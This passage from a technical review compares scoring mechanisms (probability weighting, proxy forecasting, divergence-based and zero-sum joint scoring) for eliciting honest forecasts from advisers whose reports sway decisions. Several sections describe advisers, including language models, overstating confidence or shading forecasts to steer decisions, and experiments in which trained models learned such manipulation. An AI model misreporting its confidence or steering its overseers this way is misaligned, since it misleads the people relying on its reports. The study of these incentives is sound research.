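With a threshold of 90 percent and a true confidence of 80 percent, the penalty for the lie is only 0.01 times the weight on accuracy. According to the paper's bound, an overseer who compares reported confidence with success rates may need about 600 tasks to detect an exaggeration of this size with a 5 percent chance of each type of error (a false alarm or a miss).

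Randomizing the approval does not remove the incentive to overstate confidence. Suppose the overseer approves each task with probability r, the agent's reported confidence, so that approval and refusal both remain possible. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and approval is worth 0.1, the agent maximizes 0.1r − (r − p)², where p is its actual confidence, and always reports 5 percentage points more than p.

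Dividing scores by R(a) does not help either. Let b(a) be what an adviser privately gains from action a. Under weighted scores, the adviser expects

Σ S(P_a, Q_a) + Σ R(a) b(a)

The weights remove R(a) from the first sum but cannot remove it from the second, because the decision maker does not pay b(a). The first sum is highest when the report is honest, so a small lie lowers it by only about the square of the lie's size. If the probabilities respond smoothly to the report, the same lie raises the second sum roughly in proportion to its size. Some small lie therefore benefits the adviser whenever changing the report can shift probability towards actions the adviser prefers.

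*Beyond Self-Resolution* asks how large an incentive for honesty has to be to survive such interests. It considers advisers, including language models, whose reports influence both the decision and the evaluation that determines their pay. Let γ be the least that an adviser would lose by lying if the report could not affect the evaluation, and D the most it could gain from the decision. Let ε measure how far the report can shift the probabilities of different evaluations, and L how strongly the payment depends on the evaluation. Honesty is then the best policy if

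γ > D + 2Lε

Raising all payments by a factor k multiplies γ and L but not D. With γ = 0.2, D = 0.5, L = 1 and ε = 0.05, payments more than five times as large are enough to deter lying. If ε is 0.1, no increase is enough, because the gain from influencing the evaluator grows as fast as the penalty for lying. Random audits can help by lowering ε, which falls back to 0.05 if the decision maker evaluates a randomly chosen half of the reports against a reference that the adviser cannot affect.

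Paying an adviser enough to outweigh their interest in the decision can be very expensive. If the adviser can shade a forecast by any amount, no positive γ exists, because tiny lies barely lower the expected score. If beliefs and reports come only in steps of 10 percentage points, the smallest lie lowers the expected score by 0.01 under a squared-error rule. An adviser who stands to gain $10,000 from the decision would then need more than $1 million per unit of score, before any division by R(a).

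## Mechanisms that avoid trying bad actions (2023 to 2026)

Probability weighting works only if the decision maker sometimes takes an action that looks bad. Several researchers have proposed ways to avoid this: checking forecasts against something other than the decision's outcome, changing what the score measures, and making forecasters compete with each other. All three let the decision maker choose the best-looking action more often, or always, but they have requirements that probability weighting does not.

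### Forecasting a signal instead of an outcome

In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), Wang and Pfeiffer consider a company that has developed two product lines and must decide which to put into production. The company has some evidence of its own about one of them, perhaps from a small customer trial. It asks experts to forecast what that evidence shows rather than how well the products will sell.

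1. The company privately receives a signal, favourable or unfavourable, about one of the actions.
2. The experts report in turn. For each action, they state the chance that a signal about it would be favourable.
3. After the last report, the company reveals its signal and pays each expert the ordinary net score for the action that the signal concerns.
4. The company combines the final forecasts with its own signal and takes the action most likely to succeed.

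Honest reporting is the experts' best strategy because they cannot influence the signal, so the company doesn't need to divide by R(a). It can also pay the experts before it acts. Chance still determines which forecast gets checked, since the signal could have concerned either action, but the company doesn't have to make a bad investment to check it. The experts must not know which action the signal is about, or they would have no reason to forecast the other carefully.

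The company also has to know how its signal relates to success. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulation, the signal is favourable with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. If an action has a chance p of success, the chance of a favourable signal is therefore

f = (2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p) = (1 + p)/3

and the company can recover p as 3f − 1. An expert who thinks an action has a 2/3 chance of success should forecast 5/9. (A worked example in the paper has the expert report 0.67, which is the chance of success and not of a favourable signal.)

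Because the signal is noisy, forecasts of it differ less than forecasts of the outcome, so accuracy earns a smaller reward. The expert who lowers solar's chance of profit from 2/3 to 1/3 would lower the signal forecast only from 5/9 to 4/9. The expected net score falls from 2/9 to 2/81, and to 1/81 if the company's signal is equally likely to concern wind. The company can restore it to 2/9 by multiplying all payments by 18. The expert then gains or loses 4 units half the time and receives nothing otherwise, a standard deviation of 2.8. A weighted score varies about as much when solar has a 5.6 percent chance of being chosen, but its largest payment is 12 instead of 4. If the signal were right only 55 percent of the time, the reward for accuracy would be a hundredth of what the outcome itself would provide, before allowing for the chance that the signal concerns the other action.

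Wang and Pfeiffer assume that everyone's signals are independent given the action's true quality. But if the company and the experts have all read the same consultant's report, the experts can earn money by predicting the consultant's mistakes. The company will then become more confident in those mistakes when it combines the experts' forecasts with its own signal. The company must also disclose its signal truthfully, even when reporting a different one would cost it less. It could deposit the signal with a third party before the forecasting begins.

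A company with no evidence of its own can get a signal from somebody else. In one variant, it gives an adviser a share of the profits in return for a signal, and the other experts forecast that signal. In another, it asks two people for their signals and rewards them for agreeing. It uses earlier tasks of the same kind to penalize people who agree regardless of what they have seen. This second variant doesn't need an outcome, which helps when a project takes years to succeed or fail. Neither variant works if the people who supply the signals collude with each other or with the forecasters.

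Wang and Pfeiffer tested the version in which the company has its own signal, using three learning programs as experts and a fourth as the company. The experts' forecasts settled after about 5 million rounds. The company then chose a successful action as often as an ideal statistician who had seen every signal would. The randomizing decision maker in their earlier urn simulations had fallen short of that standard. The company program drew its actions at random while it was learning to interpret the forecasts, but this didn't affect the experts' scores. Nobody seems to have tried the mechanism with people.

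### Taking predictability out of the score

Boeken and colleagues keep the outcome as the test of a forecast and change what the company charges for. Suppose an expert forecasts a chance f of profit and the true chance is p. The expected squared error is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term, called the divergence, measures the expert's mistake. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it tempts a single expert to steer the company towards solar. If the company charged only for the divergence, an honest expert would expect to pay nothing whichever investment the company made, and would have no reason to prefer one.

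The company does not know p, so it has to estimate the divergence from results. Suppose it makes n similar decisions on the basis of the same forecasts. Let n_a be the number of times it takes action a, p̂_a the share of those cases that make a profit, and f_a the forecast. The estimate is

(1/n) Σ [(p̂_a − f_a)² − p̂_a(1 − p̂_a)/(n_a − 1)]

where the sum runs over the n decisions and a is the action taken in each. The squared difference between p̂_a and f_a is too large on average, by p(1 − p)/n_a, because luck moves p̂_a away from p. The second term has exactly that average, so subtracting it leaves (f_a − p_a)².

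With two observations of an action, the bracket simplifies to a product:

(y₁ − f)(y₂ − f)

where each y is 1 for a profit and 0 for a loss. Each factor has an average of p − f, and the outcomes are independent, so the product averages (p − f)². If f is 40 percent, the product is 0.16 after two losses, 0.36 after two profits and −0.24 after one of each. With only one observation, p̂_a is always 0 or 1 and n_a − 1 is zero, so the formula is undefined. A single result cannot separate a bad forecast from bad luck. The method therefore suits a company that is choosing between solar and wind at many similar sites, but not one making a single large investment.

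The company does not need to know R(a), because an honest forecast has an expected penalty of zero for every action, however often the company takes each one. The penalties are moderate, averaging between −1/4 and 1. The method also works when forecasts influence outcomes directly, such as when a pessimistic solar forecast deters lenders, as long as some forecast would still be correct after being announced. Weighted scores, by contrast, require each investment's chance of profit to be the same whatever the forecasters report.

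In return, the company gives up most of the incentive for honesty about unlikely actions. If it never chooses wind, the wind forecast does not enter the formula, and an expert can report anything. Chen and colleagues proved that no payment formula can provide a strict incentive in that case. If the company chooses wind 10 percent of the time, an expert who claims that wind has no chance expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.4², or 0.016. Dividing by the 10 percent probability would raise the expected penalty to 0.16.

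The algebra implies two further limits. The first applies to markets, where the company would pay each forecaster for reducing the divergence. If it always chose the favourite, the solar expert would again earn nothing for an honest report and 1/9 for adding a false claim about wind. Subtracting the unpredictability makes no difference, because it already cancels when the company compares two forecasts of the same action.

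The other limit is that the expert has to know the true chances. Suppose an expert is sure that solar's chance of profit is 1/3, but thinks wind's chance is the same at all the company's sites and equally likely to be 1/5 or 3/5. The honest wind forecast is 2/5, which is certain to be wrong by 1/5, so the expected penalty is 0.04 if the company always chooses wind. If the expert reports just under 1/3 for wind, the company chooses solar and the expected penalty is zero. Taking the less attractive investment 10 percent of the time does not help, because the expected penalty is then 0.036 for honesty and 0.004 for the lie. The expert now steers the company towards investments whose chances the expert knows well, rather than towards predictable outcomes. Probability weighting avoids this because every action counts in full towards the expected penalty, whichever one the company favours.

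### When nobody knows the probabilities

A company that makes its own random draw knows R(a). But forecasts of traffic or of a treatment's effects may influence thousands of drivers or doctors, whose choices follow no published rule. Weighting the scores then requires estimating the probabilities from how often people took each action.

Boeken and colleagues compared this approach with theirs on synthetic data. The first of two actions succeeds 50 percent of the time and the second 25 percent. In one third of cases the decision maker picks an action by coin flip. Otherwise it takes the second action if the forecast is at most 40 percent for the first and at least 40 percent for the second, and takes the first action if not. This rule is deliberately designed to reward an expert for falsely reporting 40 percent for both. Without the coin flips, that report has an expected squared error of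 0.21, compared with 0.25 for the honest report, and dividing by R(a) changes nothing because R(a) is always 1. The divergence is 0.0225 for the false report and zero for the honest one. With the coin flips, the honest report is the unique best one under both the divergence and the properly weighted score.

They then simulated 10,000 data sets for each of eleven sample sizes, from 2 to 46 decisions, and scored both the correct forecasts of 50 and 25 percent and incorrect forecasts of 70 and 45 percent. The true divergence is 0 for the correct forecasts and 0.04 for the incorrect ones. The corrected formula was right on average. The simpler, uncorrected version and the score with estimated weights were both biased, but their biases shrank as the samples grew.

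These biases can be calculated when the weights are estimated from observed frequencies. With ten decisions, the uncorrected divergence of the honest forecast averages 0.041, as much as the true divergence of the incorrect forecast. The honest forecast's squared error is 0.4375 with the correct weights, but with estimated weights it averages 0.407 for ten decisions and 0.300 for two. These averages are lower because an action that never comes up adds nothing to the total, and the second action is absent from many small samples.

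Because of this bias, an expert can also lower their expected penalty by lying. The comparison could not show this because both sets of forecasts lead to the same decision probabilities. An expert who reports 40 percent for both actions makes the second one the likely choice. With the correct weights, this lie raises the expected penalty from 0.4375 to 0.47. With estimated weights and two decisions, it lowers the expected penalty from 0.300 to 0.284, and it still lowers the penalty with up to four decisions.

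Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether an unbiased estimate of the weighted score exists when the probabilities are unknown. For a fixed number of decisions, none exists. The average value of any estimate is a polynomial in the probability of an action. For the estimate to be unbiased, this average must stay the same as the probability varies, and a polynomial that is constant over a range of probabilities is also constant at zero. At zero the action never occurs, so the data contain no information about it, but the target still depends on how good the forecast for that action was. This argument does not apply to the divergence, because its target shrinks to zero along with the probability.

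A company that can wait can score forecasts without using the probabilities. It can keep making decisions until it has taken every action at least once, then pay the ordinary score for the first outcome of each action. An action with a 5 percent chance of being chosen takes 20 decisions on average to come up.

### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson needs only one decision and one outcome, but at least two forecasters. Each reports a full set of conditional forecasts without seeing the other's. After the decision maker takes action a and observes ω, forecaster 1 receives

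s(P¹_a, ω) − s(P²_a, ω)

and forecaster 2 receives the same amount with the opposite sign. With more than two, each receives their own score minus the average of the others'. For each action, the decision maker believes whichever forecast is more favourable, then takes the action that looks best.

Hudson gives the example of a hospital deciding whether to give extra care to patients who have a 90 percent chance of dying without it and a 20 percent chance with it. Under the plain quadratic score, a single forecaster expects a score of 0.82 if the hospital withholds the extra care and 0.68 if it provides it. The forecaster therefore gains by claiming that extra care is deadlier than ordinary care.

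If two forecasters both tell this lie, putting the risk of death with extra care at 95 percent, either could switch to the true figure of 20 percent. The hospital would believe the more favourable forecast and provide the care, and the honest forecaster would expect to win 1.125 from the other. If both instead claim that only 10 percent of patients die without extra care, the hospital withholds it. Either could switch to the true 90 percent and expect to win 1.28, because the hospital would still believe the other forecaster and withhold the care. Neither lie is therefore an equilibrium. When both are honest, each expects to win zero whatever the hospital does, so neither has a reason to influence its decision.

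Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth, and the forecasts for that action are correct. Only zero-sum scores of this kind can do this with a rule that treats all outcomes alike. Because the payments cancel out, the decision maker has no worst-case loss, but it will probably have to pay the forecasters to take part.

Forecasters have no strict incentive to be accurate about the other actions, but lying about an action nearly as good as the chosen one is risky. If the company would choose wind at 40 percent, an opponent can get solar chosen by reporting slightly more than 40 percent for it. Solar's true chance is 1/3, so the opponent's forecast would be off by about 7 percentage points, and anyone whose solar forecast is further off would expect to lose. The solar forecast must therefore lie between about 27 and 40 percent.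 The limits are loose for much worse actions. In the hospital example, the forecast risk of death without extra care could be anything from 20 to 100 percent.

A decision maker who wants more than this can randomize over a shortlist of acceptable actions. With one forecaster, or in a sequential market, this fails because forecasters can lie about which actions belong on the shortlist. Hudson showed that zero-sum scores solve this problem, given a few mild conditions on how the probabilities respond to forecasts. The decision maker then draws up the same shortlist as if they knew the truth, and forecasts for every action on it are honest. The scores don't need to be weighted, and the decision maker never has to try a catastrophic action.

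The crucial assumption is that the forecasters have the same beliefs. Suppose one forecaster thinks solar has a 2/3 chance of profit, the other knows it is 1/3, and both are honest. The company believes the more favourable forecast and chooses solar, the worse investment. The better-informed forecaster expects to win 2/9 if the company chooses solar and nothing if it chooses wind, so it again has an incentive to steer the decision. A company that hires experts because they know different things faces this problem. Hudson's proposal is mainly for AI systems, where one model can act as both forecasters.

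Hudson tested this in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, whose true probabilities came from a randomly generated neural network. The training allowed the models to learn how their forecasts influenced the decision. Models trained on the ordinary score became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose. But their forecasts across all actions got worse after an initial improvement, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster and more completely when the two forecasts came from slightly different versions of the model than when they came from identical copies.

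The decision maker in these experiments gave every action some chance of being chosen, so the main tests did not cover always taking the best one. Results were similar when it considered only actions that looked better than average. The models also shared their training and nearly all their information, so it is still largely unknown what happens when some models know more than others.

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026), a follow-up, also lets the forecasters choose which outcomes to distinguish. In its example, a company that values results at 10, 9, 5 or 0 is deciding whether to replace its old software. With all four outcomes listed, the old software is slightly better, at 7.6 against 7.45. If the forecast combines minor and major failures, the new software looks better, because the company cannot see that the new software's failures are mostly major. A second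 forecaster can earn a reward by splitting an outcome in a way that changes the decision, so the first has a reason to include every distinction that matters. The proof again assumes shared beliefs and gives only a weak incentive for honesty about untaken actions. The experiments tested whether models pick out useful details, such as the 35 or so pixels that let another program recognize a handwritten digit, but did not test whether the models' conditional forecasts are honest.

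A decision maker can also avoid choosing at random by asking an expert to recommend an action. However, Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that this can strictly elicit only the best action and its expected value to the decision maker, not forecasts for the other actions.

| Method | Elicits | Requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability weighting | Honest forecasts for every action | A known, positive chance of taking each action | Bad actions and very large payments |
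| Proxy forecasting | Forecasts of a signal, which the company converts into chances of success | An independent signal, truthfully disclosed | Collusion, and weak rewards if the signal is noisy |
| Divergence-based scoring | Honest forecasts for actions actually taken | At least two comparable results per action, and an expert who knows the true chances | Steering towards actions the expert knows best |
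| Joint scoring | The best action and an honest forecast for it | Two or more forecasters with the same beliefs | Steering and poor choices when one forecaster knows more |
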